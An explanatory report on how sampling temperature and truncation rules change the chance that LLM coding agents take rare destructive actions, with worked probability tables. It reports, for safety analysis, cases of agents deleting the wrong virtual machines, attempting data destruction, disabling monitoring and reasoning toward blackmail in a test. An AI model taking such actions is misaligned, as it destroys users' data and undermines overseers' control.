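# Sampling temperature, truncation and the remaining chance of rare destructive actions by AI agents

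## How a language-model agent picks its next action

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a large language model choose actions. The model produces only text, but some of that text consists of commands, which the software around the model runs on a real computer to open files, start tests, query databases or send messages. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, are among the most widely used.

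At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its text, and software called the sampler picks one. Lowering the sampler's temperature setting favours likely continuations, while raising it gives unlikely ones a greater chance. Other settings, known as truncation, exclude unlikely continuations altogether. Developers mostly use these settings to trade variety against consistency, but the settings also affect safety because some continuations are commands that delete a database. A model may give such a command a probability of one in ten thousand when nobody wants it, and thousands of copies of an agent working all day sample so often that some could still pick it.

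### One step of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail. The model has only text to work from. This text, called the state, consists of the agent's standing instructions, the developer's request, the files and command outputs received so far, and whatever the model has already written.

The model takes in the state as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it produces new text one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary, usually many thousands of them, it computes a raw score, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

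p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A token whose logit is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) lower than another's is ten times less likely. No token with a finite logit has a probability of zero, so under plain sampling every command is possible in every state.

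Say the model's text has just reached the beginning of a shell command, and shrink the vocabulary to four tokens with invented logits:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `python` (run a program) | 12 | 84.37% |
| `ls` (list files) | 10 | 11.42% |
| `cat` (show a file) | 9 | 4.20% |
| `rm` (delete files) | 3 | 0.01% |

The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.8437 gives `python`, one from there to 0.9579 gives `ls`, one from there to 0.9999 gives `cat`, and anything higher gives `rm`. The system adds the chosen token to the state and repeats the computation for the next token.

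The model generates a command one token at a time. After `rm`, it still has to produce options and a path. Each token has a probability given everything before it, and the probability of the full command is the product of these. The path might be a scratch folder, which is harmless to delete, or the folder that holds the company's customer records. A destructive `rm` command is therefore less likely than the token `rm`, by an amount that depends on how likely the harmless endings are. But other outputs can do the same damage, such as a one-line database statement or a long Python script with a single destructive line. The chance that the agent does the damage at this step is the sum of the probabilities of every output that would do it.

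Once the command is complete it counts as a tool call. The surrounding software (developers call it the scaffold or harness) executes it and adds the output to the text, and the model computes its next logits from the longer state. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write this loop down formally. At step k the model receives a context C_k and generates a response G_k, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls; the environment answers with a result R_k. The trajectory is everything in order:

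τ = C_1 ⊕ G_1 ⊕ R_1 ⊕ G_2 ⊕ R_2 ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

The sign ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. A step is one round of the loop and can take hundreds or thousands of token draws. Bjarnason and his co-authors had agents repair real software bugs in 60,000 runs, and the agents made 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

In the tested agents, nothing drops out of the context, so an odd token near the start stays there and shifts the probabilities of every later token. Other agents shorten or summarise old text to save room, which makes the history harder to follow but doesn't change the loop. The model can correct a wrong sentence in the next one, but when a tool call deletes something, the deletion has already happened by the time the call's output comes back.

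### Reasoning tokens come from the same draw

Most current models write out some reasoning before they act. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models can generate a long chain of thought before the output the user sees. The sampler picks these reasoning tokens the same way it picks the tokens of a command, with logits, softmax and a random number.

This complicates the idea of "the probability of the action". Write s for the state before the step, r for a possible stretch of reasoning and a for the action. Then

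P(a | s) = Σ_r P(r | s) · P(a | s, r)

The probability of an action is the sum, over every possible stretch of reasoning, of the probability of that reasoning multiplied by the probability of the action after it. This total can be one in ten thousand for two different reasons. In one case, the reasoning is sensible, but the model samples a very unlikely token while writing the command. In the other, the reasoning takes a rare turn early on, for instance by concluding that an old database is left over from an abandoned experiment. After that sentence, a command to delete the database may have a probability of 95%, because it follows naturally from the text so far.

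Judged only by the logits at its start, the command is very unlikely in the first case and almost certain in the second. The sampler's settings apply to every token in both cases, but the draw that matters happens at a different point in each.

### The decoding settings

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into tokens. To apply a temperature T, the sampler divides every logit by T before softmax. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a T below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and a T above 1 shifts it toward the unlikely ones.

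Greedy decoding uses no random number and always takes the most probable token. It is also called temperature zero because sampling approaches this rule as T shrinks toward zero, though T can't equal zero in the formula, which divides by T.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, then rescales in the same way. Both are forms of truncation, and developers can combine either with a temperature.

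There is no standard temperature, even for coding. Bjarnason and his co-authors ran three models at the temperatures their developers suggest, which were 0.2 for Devstral-2, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview.

### What counts as a destructive action

A destructive action is a tool call that deletes or damages something valuable, that nobody asked for, and that is hard to undo. This definition excludes deleting temporary files and the remains of old builds, which agents do often, because those files have little value. It also excludes wiping a test database on request, and deleting a source file by mistake if the version-control system can quickly restore it.

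The middle condition, whether the action was "asked for", is hard to judge when a request is vague. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". An agent can respond to the first with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and to the second with `git reset --hard`, which discards changes that the developer has not yet saved to the project's history. Whether the developer asked for either depends on what they had in mind, which the state may not record. An agent can also apply permission to the wrong target. In an internal case reported by OpenAI, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines, and GPT-5.6 Sol, unable to find them, ran its cleanup on three others.

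Going by OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rate of severe misbehaviour in recent models is on the order of one in ten thousand. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had the model write a new final turn for each in a simulation, and flagged 34 of the results for severe misbehaviour, which is 0.063%, or about six in ten thousand.

The figure should be lowered for use here. OpenAI's category includes deleting cloud data without approval, but it also includes disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive files, so deletions alone must be rarer than the total. The four flagged cases the company describes involve credentials, safeguards and permissions. A final turn can also contain many tool calls, so the chance per step is lower than the chance per turn. One in ten thousand per step is probably high for a current model on an ordinary day, though it would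 be low for a hard or confusing task. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company says scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### From one step to a run, and from a run to all copies

A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a destructive action is more or less negligible for a single step, but the chance per step, the chance per trajectory and the number of such actions across all deployed copies are different quantities. An operator who has measured one of them can be badly wrong about the others.

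Let p now stand for the chance of a destructive action at one step (it has nothing to do with the threshold in top-p). The agent gets through one step without damage with probability 1 − p. To get through n steps it has to manage this n times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one destructive action in the run is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has probability p = 0.0001 of being destructive, an agent completes a run of n = 200 steps without a destructive action with probability 0.9999^200, or about 0.980. The chance of at least one destructive action is therefore about 2% per run. Multiplying n by p gives a good approximation when the result is small, and here it also gives 0.02. For a run of 31 steps, the average in the bug-repair experiments, the chance is about 0.3%. Two hundred steps is long by comparison, but plausible for an agent that works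 on its own for hours.

A company that starts 1,000 such 200-step runs a day should expect about 20 of them to include a destructive action. The number of runs can be far larger. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, many of them in deliberate internal tests. At that scale, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a destructive action per run would mean thousands of destructive actions. A developer with one agent and one project may never see any, and could reasonably conclude that the problem does not exist.

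The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that p is the same at each of them. Neither is quite true. The chance depends on the state, and OpenAI found an example: its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they came across edits that the user had made while the agent was working. The steps are not independent either, since each one leaves its text in the context of the next. The repair is easy enough on paper. Let p_k be the chance at step k given that nothing destructive has happened before it, and the chance for the run becomes

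1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This version is exact but much harder to use, because nobody knows the separate p_k, and a company can usually measure only an average over many states. The expected rate across copies of the agent is also an average. If one confusing folder layout appears in a thousand projects at once, a thousand agents meet the same state, so instead of 20 events each day there may be few or none for a month and then a large number in one afternoon.

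The average also hides how the risk is spread across states, which matters more for decoding. An average of one in ten thousand could mean that every state carries exactly that chance of a delete command. It could also mean that the command is practically certain in one state out of 10,000 and has no chance in the others. If an agent meets its states at random, the chance of a deletion in a run of 200 steps is about 2% in both cases. But when the sampler picks an action, the delete command is the least likely option in the first case and the most likely option in the one dangerous state of the second.

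Anyone who sets the temperature of an agent with access to something valuable needs to know how much of the chance of a destructive action each setting removes, and which part remains however low the temperature or tight the cut-off.

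## What temperature does to a one-in-ten-thousand action

Temperature changes the odds between any two tokens by a rule short enough to use on paper. Softmax divides exp(z_i/T) by the same sum for every token, so the sum cancels in a ratio:

p_i(T) / p_j(T) = exp((z_i − z_j)/T) = (p_i(1) / p_j(1))^(1/T)

The sampler raises the odds at T = 1 to the power 1/T, so it squares them at T = 0.5 and takes their square root at T = 2. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a customer-support agent a logit of 2.5 for looking up an order and −1.0 for denying the request. The lookup is then 33 times as likely as the denial at T = 1, about 1,100 times as likely at T = 0.5, and less than six times as likely at T = 2.

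The other tokens don't affect these odds, though they do affect the probabilities, which must add up to one. The calculation doesn't require the logits either. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T.

### One token against one alternative

Take the simplest case. A destructive command hangs on a single token with a probability of 0.0001, and one harmless token has the remaining 0.9999. The odds are 1 to 9,999, and the rule does the rest:

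| T | Probability of the destructive token | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| 0.7 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 520,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| 1.3 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,200 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 465 |
| 2 | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 101 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes a one-in-ten-thousand action about fifty times less likely, and raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes the action about twenty times more likely.

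If an agent faces the same decision at each of 200 steps, the chance of at least one destructive action is about 2% at T = 1, 0.04% (one run in 2,600) at T = 0.7, and 35% at T = 1.5. A company that starts 1,000 such runs a day would have about 20 runs with a destructive action per day at T = 1, one every two or three days at T = 0.7, and about 350 per day at T = 1.5.

The lowest temperatures are not always available. Providers usually suggest 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), because colder models tend to get stuck repeating themselves. At 0.6, the destructive token has a chance of about one in 4.6 million. At 0.2, the setting that Devstral-2's developer suggests, the formula gives 10⁻²⁰, which means that this kind of accident has practically vanished. That figure is not an estimate of an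 agent's risk, because whatever risk remains must come from elsewhere, above all from states in which the destructive token is the likely one.

The rule also works in reverse, which matters to anyone who uses a failure rate from someone else's tests. Suppose an agent picks the destructive token once in 10,000 decisions in tests run at T = 0.7. At T = 1, the same model in the same state would pick it about 16 times in 10,000. If the tests had instead measured that one-in-10,000 rate at T = 0.2, the rate at T = 1 would be about one in seven. A low failure rate measured at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a deployment at a higher temperature.

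### A thousand unlikely tokens

Now suppose the model has written most of a delete command and has to name a folder. The right folder has a probability of 0.9999, and a thousand other folders, all valuable, have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each. The total chance of a destructive action is still 0.0001, so at T = 1 counting accidents would not distinguish this state from the previous one.

At other temperatures they come apart:

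| T | Total for the 1,000 tokens | Compared with a single token of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 times lower |
| 0.7 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 19 times lower |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | the same |
| 1.3 | 0.41% | 5 times higher |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | 10 times higher |
| 2 | 24% | 24 times higher |

The reason is that temperature acts on each token's own odds, and each of these tokens starts much further behind. If m tokens share a total probability ε equally, and nearly everything else sits on one dominant token, their combined odds against it are approximately

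m · (ε/m)^(1/T) = ε^(1/T) · m^(1 − 1/T)

The first factor is the odds the action would have if all its probability were on a single token. The second is the effect of spreading that probability over many tokens. For a thousand tokens, the second factor is 10 at T = 1.5 and about 32 at T = 2. The table shows 24 at T = 2 because it uses probabilities, which can't exceed one, rather than odds.

Raising the temperature can move much of a real model's probability into the tail. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, stopped Llama-3.1-8B partway through a science-fiction story and counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability. It took four tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000.

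Most of those tokens, though, are irrelevant word fragments rather than destructive ones. *Top-nσ* (2024) describes them as a "noisy region" of the logits that dominates at high temperatures. A deletion needs a command that the computer can run, and an agent stops producing those at very high temperatures. When Roush and colleagues let a coding agent sample from the full vocabulary at T = 2, its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. So the 24% in the last row probably overstates the danger for a working agent. The rows for 1.3 and 1.5 are more worrying, because at those temperatures some agents may still write valid commands but occasionally name the wrong folder.

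### Four choices in a row

The same 0.0001 can also come from four ordinary decisions. The model skips a check it would normally make, deletes files instead of moving them aside, names the live folder instead of the scratch folder, and adds the option that suppresses the confirmation prompt. Each of these choices has a probability of 10%, and the other 90% goes to a harmless alternative that prevents the destructive action. No single choice looks alarming, and the probability of all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

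At T = 0.5 the odds at each choice go from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 81. That is a probability of 1/82, and four in a row have a probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. At T = 2 the odds at each choice become 1 to 3. The probability is then one quarter, and four in a row come to 0.39%. Compared with the single unlikely token, which had 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.99%, the staged action reacts less to temperature in both directions. (The difference is much larger under truncation, which can cut a very unlikely token but will often keep one that has 10%.)

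Cooling each token to T = 0.5 gives different probabilities from squaring the probability of each complete outcome and rescaling. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the belief that the two are equivalent "a common misconception". In the example above, the harmless exits have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, and the destructive action has 0.0001. Squaring all five and rescaling gives the destructive action a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, roughly half of what token-by-token cooling gives. For T = 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives it 0.72%, nearly twice what token-by-token sampling gives.

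*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a short proof that the gap comes from the rescaling. A real sampler has to make the probabilities add up to one at every token, so it divides the reweighted probabilities by their sum each time. At T = 0.5 that sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The sampler divides by it once if the model leaves at the first exit, but four times on the way to the destructive action. Because 0.82 is below one, each division makes the result larger. At T = 2 the sum is 1.26, so each division makes the result smaller. Reweighting whole actions would mean dividing only once, but by a sum over every possible text, which has far too many terms to compute.

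Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual method "myopic" and show how it can change the ranking of actions. In their example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers have the remaining 0.1. Two of the options begin with "tap", so the first token is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3. At T = 0.5, if the irrelevant answers also share one first token, "tap cabinet" and "tap door" rise to 39% each, and "close door" falls to 20%. The model rated the three options equally, but sampling favors the two that share a first token.

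Destructive commands also share first tokens. In a variant of the thousand-folder example, the model has not yet started its command. `rm` has a probability of 0.0001, and the thousand folders, all valuable, are equally likely to follow it. Once the model has written `rm`, the damage is certain at any temperature, so the chance of damage depends only on that token. This chance is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 0.7, instead of the earlier 10⁻⁷, and 1% at T = 2, instead of 24%. The thousand complete commands have the same probabilities as before, but the unlikely choice now comes before the point where they diverge instead of at that point. An operator who knows only the probability of each complete command therefore can't work out how a new temperature will change it.

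### Which tokens gain and which lose

So far, cooling has made the destructive action rarer and heating has made it more common. That is not a general law. To see which way a given token moves, take the logarithm of its probability,

log p_i(T) = z_i/T − log Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

and differentiate with respect to T:

d log p_i / dT = (z̄ − z_i) / T²

Here z̄ is the average logit, with each token weighted by its probability at temperature T. As the temperature rises, tokens with logits below this average become more likely, and those with logits above it become less likely.

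The most probable token is never below the average, so cooling always raises its probability and heating never does, unless all the tokens are tied. The reverse is true of the least probable token, which is never above the average. A destructive token with a chance of one in ten thousand at T = 1 is normally far below the average, so it becomes less likely as the sampler cools. In an unusual state where it is the most probable token, the same formula shows that cooling makes it more likely.

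As the temperature T rises, a token whose logit is between the highest and lowest can first gain probability and then lose it. Raising T moves probability to tokens with low logits, which lowers the probability-weighted average logit (Mattei and Loureiro's results imply that its slope is minus the variance of the logits divided by T²). A token gains probability while its logit is below this average and loses probability once the average falls below its logit. Because the average only falls, this change can happen at most once for each token, so the token's probability has a single peak.

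The probability of a one-in-ten-thousand token can easily peak at a temperature that people actually use. In one example, a harmless token has probability 0.9998 at T = 1, the destructive token has 0.0001, and 100,000 junk tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally. The destructive token's probability rises from 0.01% at T = 1 to 0.20% at T = 1.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.30% just below T = 1.8. At that point the junk tokens hold about 44% of the probability and have lowered the average logit to that of the destructive token. The destructive token's probability then falls to 0.24% at T = 2 and 0.05% at T = 3. This drop doesn't make the agent safer in any useful sense, because almost everything it writes at T = 3 is junk.

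Complete answers seem to follow the same pattern, although the formula covers only single tokens. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, had four models answer coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically 1,500 times at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The chance of a correct answer almost always had a single peak. For some questions, the chance was one under greedy decoding and fell as the temperature rose. For the rest, it started at zero, rose to a maximum and then fell. Nobody knows whether the chance of a destructive action follows this pattern. If it does, the chance of an action that greedy decoding never takes in a given state would start at zero and rise with temperature up to some maximum.

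### Cooling the reasoning

Temperature also applies to the reasoning tokens, so it changes both the probability of each stretch of reasoning and the probability of the action that follows it. One can rise while the other falls.

In the earlier example, an agent mistakes an old database for a leftover. If that mistake depends on a single token with a probability of 0.000105 at T = 1, and the delete command follows 95% of the time, the total probability of deletion is 0.0001. At T = 0.7, the command follows the mistake 98.5% of the time, because it is the top choice at that point. But the probability of the mistake falls to about two in a million, and the total probability of deletion falls with it to about the same level. Lowering the temperature therefore works almost as well here as it did on the single token in the first table.

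Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. A token's entropy measures how spread out the probabilities were when the model chose it. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was practically certain of them, and ordinary changes of temperature would hardly affect them. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Wang and colleagues call these tokens forks, because the reasoning can take a turn at them. Typical forks are "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since".

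Some of those words lead the model to recheck its reasoning, and lowering the temperature can suppress them. Suppose that at T = 1, after a wrong conclusion, the model starts its next sentence with "Wait" 20% of the time and otherwise continues towards the deletion. At T = 0.5, the 20% becomes 6%. This matters little when the wrong conclusion was a rare accident, because the lower temperature has made the accident thousands of times rarer. But when the conclusion is the model's usual reading of a confusing state, the lower temperature makes the mistake more common and also makes the model less likely to recheck it. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt the model's mathematics scores much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Their evidence is about solving problems rather than deleting things, but it suggests that the less likely branches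 at a fork are often useful.

Lowering the temperature can also make a model favor an option that it would otherwise choose less than half of the time. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied why reasoning models repeat themselves at low temperatures, and one of their explanations does not depend on looping. If the right next step is hard to learn and the model can't tell it apart from several similar steps, training leads the model to divide the probability among them, while an easy, well-learned step keeps all of its own. Suppose that at T = 1 five hard steps share 70% equally and the easy step has 30%, so each hard step has 14%. The easy step rises to 48% at T = 0.5 and 90% at T = 0.2, and greedy decoding takes it every time.

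In the experiments by Pipis and colleagues, the easy step was to go back and repeat something. For a coding agent, it could be to delete a broken folder and start over, when the proper repair could take many forms and the model's probability is spread across them. Pipis and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from the odds rule. It is the thousand-folder example in reverse, because lowering the temperature now reduces the total probability of the safe actions.

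An average score would probably not reveal this. In *LoOPSD* (2026), the unmodified Qwen3-4B solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when it reasoned at temperature zero and 73.9% at T = 1, with greedy decoding for the final answer both times. Two settings with nearly the same average can still fail on different problems. A more direct method is to restart the model after a particular sentence of its reasoning and count what it does next. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this with 100 continuations per sentence, for models that had reasoned their way to blackmail in a test scenario. That is far too few to detect a one-in-ten-thousand action directly, but enough to identify a sentence that raises the action's chance to 95%.

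## What top-k, top-p and min-p remove and what they leave

At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some chance of selection unless the sampler truncates the distribution. Truncation sets the probability of most tokens to exactly zero, so the sampler will never pick them from the same state, however many times the agent runs. This can eliminate a destructive action with a one in ten thousand chance if that chance comes from one very unlikely token, but it may not if the chance comes from several fairly likely tokens in sequence.

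### The three algorithms

Under top-k, top-p and min-p alike, the sampler sorts the tokens by probability, cuts the list at some point, rescales what remains and draws a token. Only the place of the cut differs:

- Top-k cuts after the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p adds up the probabilities from the top and cuts after the token at which the total reaches p.
- Min-p multiplies the highest probability by a fixed fraction and cuts every token below the result.

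Here is what each does to the four-token vocabulary from the start of the report, at T = 1:

| Next token | Model | Top-k 40 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `python` | 84.37% | 84.37% | 88.08% | 88.08% |
| `ls` | 11.42% | 11.42% | 11.92% | 11.92% |
| `cat` | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0 | 0 |
| `rm` | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k 40 changes nothing, since there are only four tokens. Top-p 0.95 keeps only `python` and `ls`, which together reach 95.79%. Min-p 0.1 keeps the same two, because its floor is a tenth of the top token's 84.37%, or 8.44%, and `cat` falls below that. Both rules remove `rm`, but they also remove `cat`, a harmless command that the model would have used about one time in 24.

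### Rules for better prose

Researchers invented all three rules to improve generated text. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k sampling with k = 10 to generate stories. Sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes produced a very unlikely word, and the rest of the story could then go wrong because the model had never been trained on such mistakes.

A fixed k doesn't suit language well, though. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, and a large k lets in unsuitable words where only one or two would. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed top-p, which they called nucleus sampling. Top-p keeps more tokens when the model spreads probability over many of them and fewer when the probability is concentrated on a few. They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and attributed its incoherent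 samples to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, whose combined probability was too high.

Min-p came later, for people who wanted creative text at high temperatures. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction of 0.05 to 0.1. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "dispersion of". The model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

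Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an explanation of where the tail comes from. During training, a model incurs a loss of −log P for each word that actually comes next, and this loss grows without limit as P approaches zero. One word that the model had ruled out would make the loss infinite, so training leaves a little probability on everything. Hewitt and his co-authors describe the result as a mixture:

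P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

P_true is the distribution of the words that really could come next, Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to one. Adding Q is called smoothing. On this account, truncation should undo the smoothing by removing the words that have probability only because of Q.

This is less encouraging for destructive commands than it sounds. Suppose smoothing accounts for as much as 20% of the probability, spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each token then gets about four in a million from Q. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand has 25 times as much, so nearly all of its probability must come from P_true. `rm` can plausibly be such a token, because people do type it at a command prompt. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting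 all tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. That guarantee keeps out gibberish, but it doesn't keep out `rm -rf` followed by the wrong folder, because a person could plausibly write that.

In practice, top-p removes much more than smoothing. It can cut a word with a probability of up to 1 − p if more likely words already add up to at least p. GPT-2 gives "Trump" a 96% probability after "Donald", so top-p 0.95 leaves no other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues count this as a fault, but it is the reason top-p helps at all when the word it cuts is a delete command.

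The choice among these rules may matter little for accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen small open-weight models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Six of them lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because they rambled or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered much of the loss in the models on which La Rosa tried it. But in models that stayed accurate, no truncation rule clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not carry over to current agents.

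### One very unlikely token

Truncation works best in the simplest case, where a destructive command depends on one token with a probability of 0.0001 and one harmless token has the other 0.9999. The harmless token reaches 95% by itself, so top-p 0.95 reduces the destructive token's probability to zero. Min-p 0.1 does the same. If an agent meets this decision 200 times in a run, its chance of a destructive action falls from 2% to zero.

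Top-k 40 keeps the token because it ranks second. The rule uses only rank, and when the model is almost certain, even a one-in-ten-thousand token ranks near the top. The token's chance stays at 0.0001, and any later increase in temperature will raise it.

Top-k does somewhat better when there are many unlikely tokens. In the example with a thousand wrong folders at 10⁻⁷ each, top-k 40 keeps the right folder and 39 wrong ones. This reduces the total probability of choosing a wrong folder from 10⁻⁴ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1, and from 24% to 1.2% at T = 2. Top-p 0.95 removes all thousand wrong folders at T = 1.

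Keeping a token for its rank alone can cause more errors, as an experiment by Roush and colleagues shows. Their coding agents used top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are close to the highest one, often a single token. When they changed the rule to always keep the two most probable tokens, the number of commands the computer could not parse rose from 0.04 to 1.4 per run at T = 1.5. Unparseable commands are usually harmless, but an unlikely second token could also be a valid name for the wrong folder.

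A token with probability 0.0001 can also survive top-p 0.95, but only in an unusual state. The tokens ranked above it must add up to less than 0.95, which leaves more than 0.05 for it and the tokens ranked below it. Each of these has a probability of at most 0.0001, so there must be more than 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500 of them. In general, a token with probability q can survive top-p only if more than (1 − p)/q tokens, itself included, have a probability of q or less. For the same token, top-p 0.9 requires more than 1,000 such tokens, and top-p 0.99 requires more than 100.

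Min-p is stricter here. A min-p of 0.1 keeps the token only if the most probable token has a probability of no more than 0.001, which means the model is spreading its probability over at least a thousand tokens.

Next-token distributions in prose are sometimes very flat. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 with top-p allows over ten thousand continuations after the single word "The". When Roush and colleagues had ten models write long texts at T = 1, top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step but a mean of 73, so it must have kept a great many at a minority of steps. The distribution is rarely this flat in the middle of a shell command, but it might be at the start of a sentence in the model's reasoning, where a rare word could begin a line of thought that leads to a deletion.

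### Four fairly likely choices

The staged deletion from the previous section, four choices of 10% against 90% that together have a probability of 0.0001, gets through untouched.

At each of the four stages, top-p 0.95 starts with the harmless token. Its probability is 90%, short of the 95% threshold, so the sampler also keeps the next token, which is the dangerous one. The two add up to 100%, so rescaling changes nothing, and the probability of the action stays at 0.0001.

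Min-p 0.1 narrowly fails to remove the dangerous token. The floor is a tenth of the top token's 90%, or 9%, and the dangerous token has 10%. With only two options, the rule removes any token below one in eleven, about 9.1%. If two harmless tokens had 45% each instead, the floor would be 4.5%, and the rule would keep the dangerous token by a wider margin.

Truncation works on one token at a time, and the probability of the whole action never enters the calculation. An action survives if every one of its tokens survives, however small their product. Splitting the same 0.0001 into different numbers of equal choices, each against a single alternative, shows where the line falls:

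| Equal choices | Probability of each | Top-k 40 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | stays at 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | stays at 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.6% | stays at 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | stays at 0.0001 | stays at 0.0001 | stays at 0.0001 |
| 5 | 15.8% | stays at 0.0001 | stays at 0.0001 | stays at 0.0001 |

Truncation blocks an action more easily when the probabilities of its choices are unequal, because removing any one choice is enough. Probabilities of 20%, 20%, 10% and 2.5% also multiply to 0.0001, but top-p 0.95 blocks that action by removing the last choice.

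A tighter setting, such as top-p 0.8, would cut the 10% tokens, but it would also leave the agent in the first table with `python` as its only command, since `python` alone has more than 80% of the probability. No reasonable setting removes an action that depends on thirteen fifty-fifty choices, which has a probability of 0.5¹³, or about 0.00012, because even top-p 0.6 keeps both options in each choice.

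Real deletions probably resemble the staged case more than the single unlikely token, although this is a guess. A delete command is ordinary text for a coding agent, and it is often destructive because of an earlier misunderstanding. Such misunderstandings can build up over a long stretch of reasoning, at the forks that Wang and colleagues identified. Truncation has almost no effect at these forks because several continuations are plausible.

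### What rescaling adds

Cutting some tokens makes the others more likely, and a destructive token may be among the others. For top-p the increase has a simple limit. The kept tokens hold at least 0.95 of the probability, so dividing by their sum multiplies each of them by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.053. For a command of 20 tokens, the factor is at most

(1/0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.8

Top-p 0.95 can therefore raise the chance of a command from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.8 in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if it cuts a full 5% at every token, and it cuts far less for most tokens in a command. A more typical case is a variant of the four choices in which the harmless option has 85%, the dangerous one has 10%, and many rare tokens share the other 5%. If top-p removes the rare tokens, the chance of each dangerous choice rises to 10.5% and the chance of the whole action rises to 1.2 in 10,000.

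The limit is useful for a command but not for a long chain of reasoning, because over 200 tokens the factor could be as large as 28,000.

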